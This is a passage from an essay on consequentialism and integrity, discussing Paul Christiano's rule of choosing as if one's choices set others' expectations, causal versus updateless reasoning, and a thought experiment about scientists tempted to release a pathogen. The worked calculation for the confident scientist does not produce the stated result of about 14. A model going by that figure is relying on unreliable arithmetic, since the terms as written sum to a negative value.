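In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) looks for a more stable kind of restraint in what other people expect. He pretends that picking an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it, then chooses the option whose consequences he likes best. If he is tempted to pass on a friend's secret, he takes into account that she might never have told him if she had known he would pass it on. She has already told him, but he decides as if he didn't know that yet.

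This rule gives the scientist a strong reason to refrain. If everyone had known she was the kind of person who would release a pathogen, no laboratory would have given her access to one. She would have had no chance to prevent the plague and would have lost her career, whereas refraining at least lets her keep her career. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many similar scientists there are.

Christiano defends the pretence that his choice controls what people expect of him. He says their expectations are based on their experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he might do, and their reading of his character. Together these must account for all of what people expect, so he thinks the pretence leads to about the right decision.

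Much of his reasoning is causal. His conduct affects his reputation and how people later treat him and others like him. If people can read his character, being trustworthy causes them to trust him. But he also considers the correlation between his choices and those of similar people, and that someone who predicts him well is roughly simulating his reasoning. He acknowledges that some of his reasons matter only because he doesn't follow causal decision theory.

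DiGiovanni argues that being a certain kind of person is largely a habit built up over time, and that the habit influences others through ordinary causation. A causal theorist could therefore cultivate integrity in advance and get most of its everyday benefits. One of DiGiovanni's readers objects that trying to acquire a habit isn't the same as being that kind of person. The causal account still seems to explain most ordinary cases of keeping promises and secrets.

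It explains less in the scientist's case. By the time she has the pathogen, the laboratory has already trusted her, and nothing she does now will change that. Apart from what may happen to her and others if people find out, her reason to follow Christiano's rule is no longer causal. She has to accept some form of updateless choice, deciding as if she didn't know she already had access.

Christiano argues that integrity benefits an agent even when discovery is unlikely. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of detecting Bob's bad behaviour. To deter him equally, the penalty must be ten times as large in the 5% case. Alice also sees a tenth as many instances of behaviour that is this hard to detect, so each one she sees affects her opinion of him about ten times as much. Bob's expected penalty is therefore the same in both cases (0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10).

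This argument works for small betrayals but not for catastrophes. Someone who has killed 10 million people already faces the most severe punishment available, so nobody can increase it to make up for a low chance of catching her. And if a pathogen killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish whoever released it.

Christiano's rule is not absolute. A promise gets "tallied up like any other cost or benefit", and he says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself give away a secret. He does think integrity works best when it is straightforward instead of conditional, partly because people find straightforward integrity easier than calculating when they can get away with less. Six years later he still broadly endorsed the rule and was more sympathetic to ECL, but he also thought his attempts to justify other moral intuitions by their consequences had involved some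 motivated reasoning.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

A safeguard has to stop the forty careless scientists, none of whom thinks of himself as careless. Each believes that his release would save 10 million lives and that he belongs with the careful ones. Suppose one of them estimates δ at 0.3 for the eleven scientists who really are careful and 0.05 for the other thirty-nine careless ones. His calculation is then:

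10 + 11 × 0.3 × 10 − 39 × 0.05 × 15 ≈ 14

He releases the pathogen with EDT's approval. If all forty make the same estimates, all forty release theirs.

Overestimating the benefits has the same result. With the original correlations, the evidence about other scientists subtracts 50 million lives from the value of releasing the pathogen. That is enough to stop someone who expects to save 10 million lives, but not someone who expects to save 60 million. If she thinks the release will prevent human extinction, the subtraction barely changes her estimate of its value.

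An absolute prohibition on killing innocent people doesn't include an estimate of the benefits, so overestimating them can't overturn it. If all fifty-one scientists obeyed such a prohibition, they would avoid the loss of 600 million lives to the careless ones, but they would also forgo the 110 million that the careful ones could have saved, and an absolutist has to accept that loss. The prohibition also restrains only people who keep to it, and a confident person may persuade herself that it was never meant for a case like hers. A clause allowing exceptions to prevent disasters would make this easy, since all fifty-one believe they are preventing one.

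Why someone obeys a rule can affect how firmly she holds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the rule should aim at the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Someone who obeys only because obedience usually has the best results will find it difficult to follow Berkeley's advice. She has a reason to calculate again whenever her case looks unusual, and all of these scientists think their cases are unusual.

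*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* observes that people more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who merely doesn't want a reputation as a liar. It suggests that people may be suspicious of Christiano's kind of integrity for the same reason. A laboratory choosing whom to trust with a pathogen would have a similar reason to prefer someone who abhors mass killing over someone who has calculated that she shouldn't do it.
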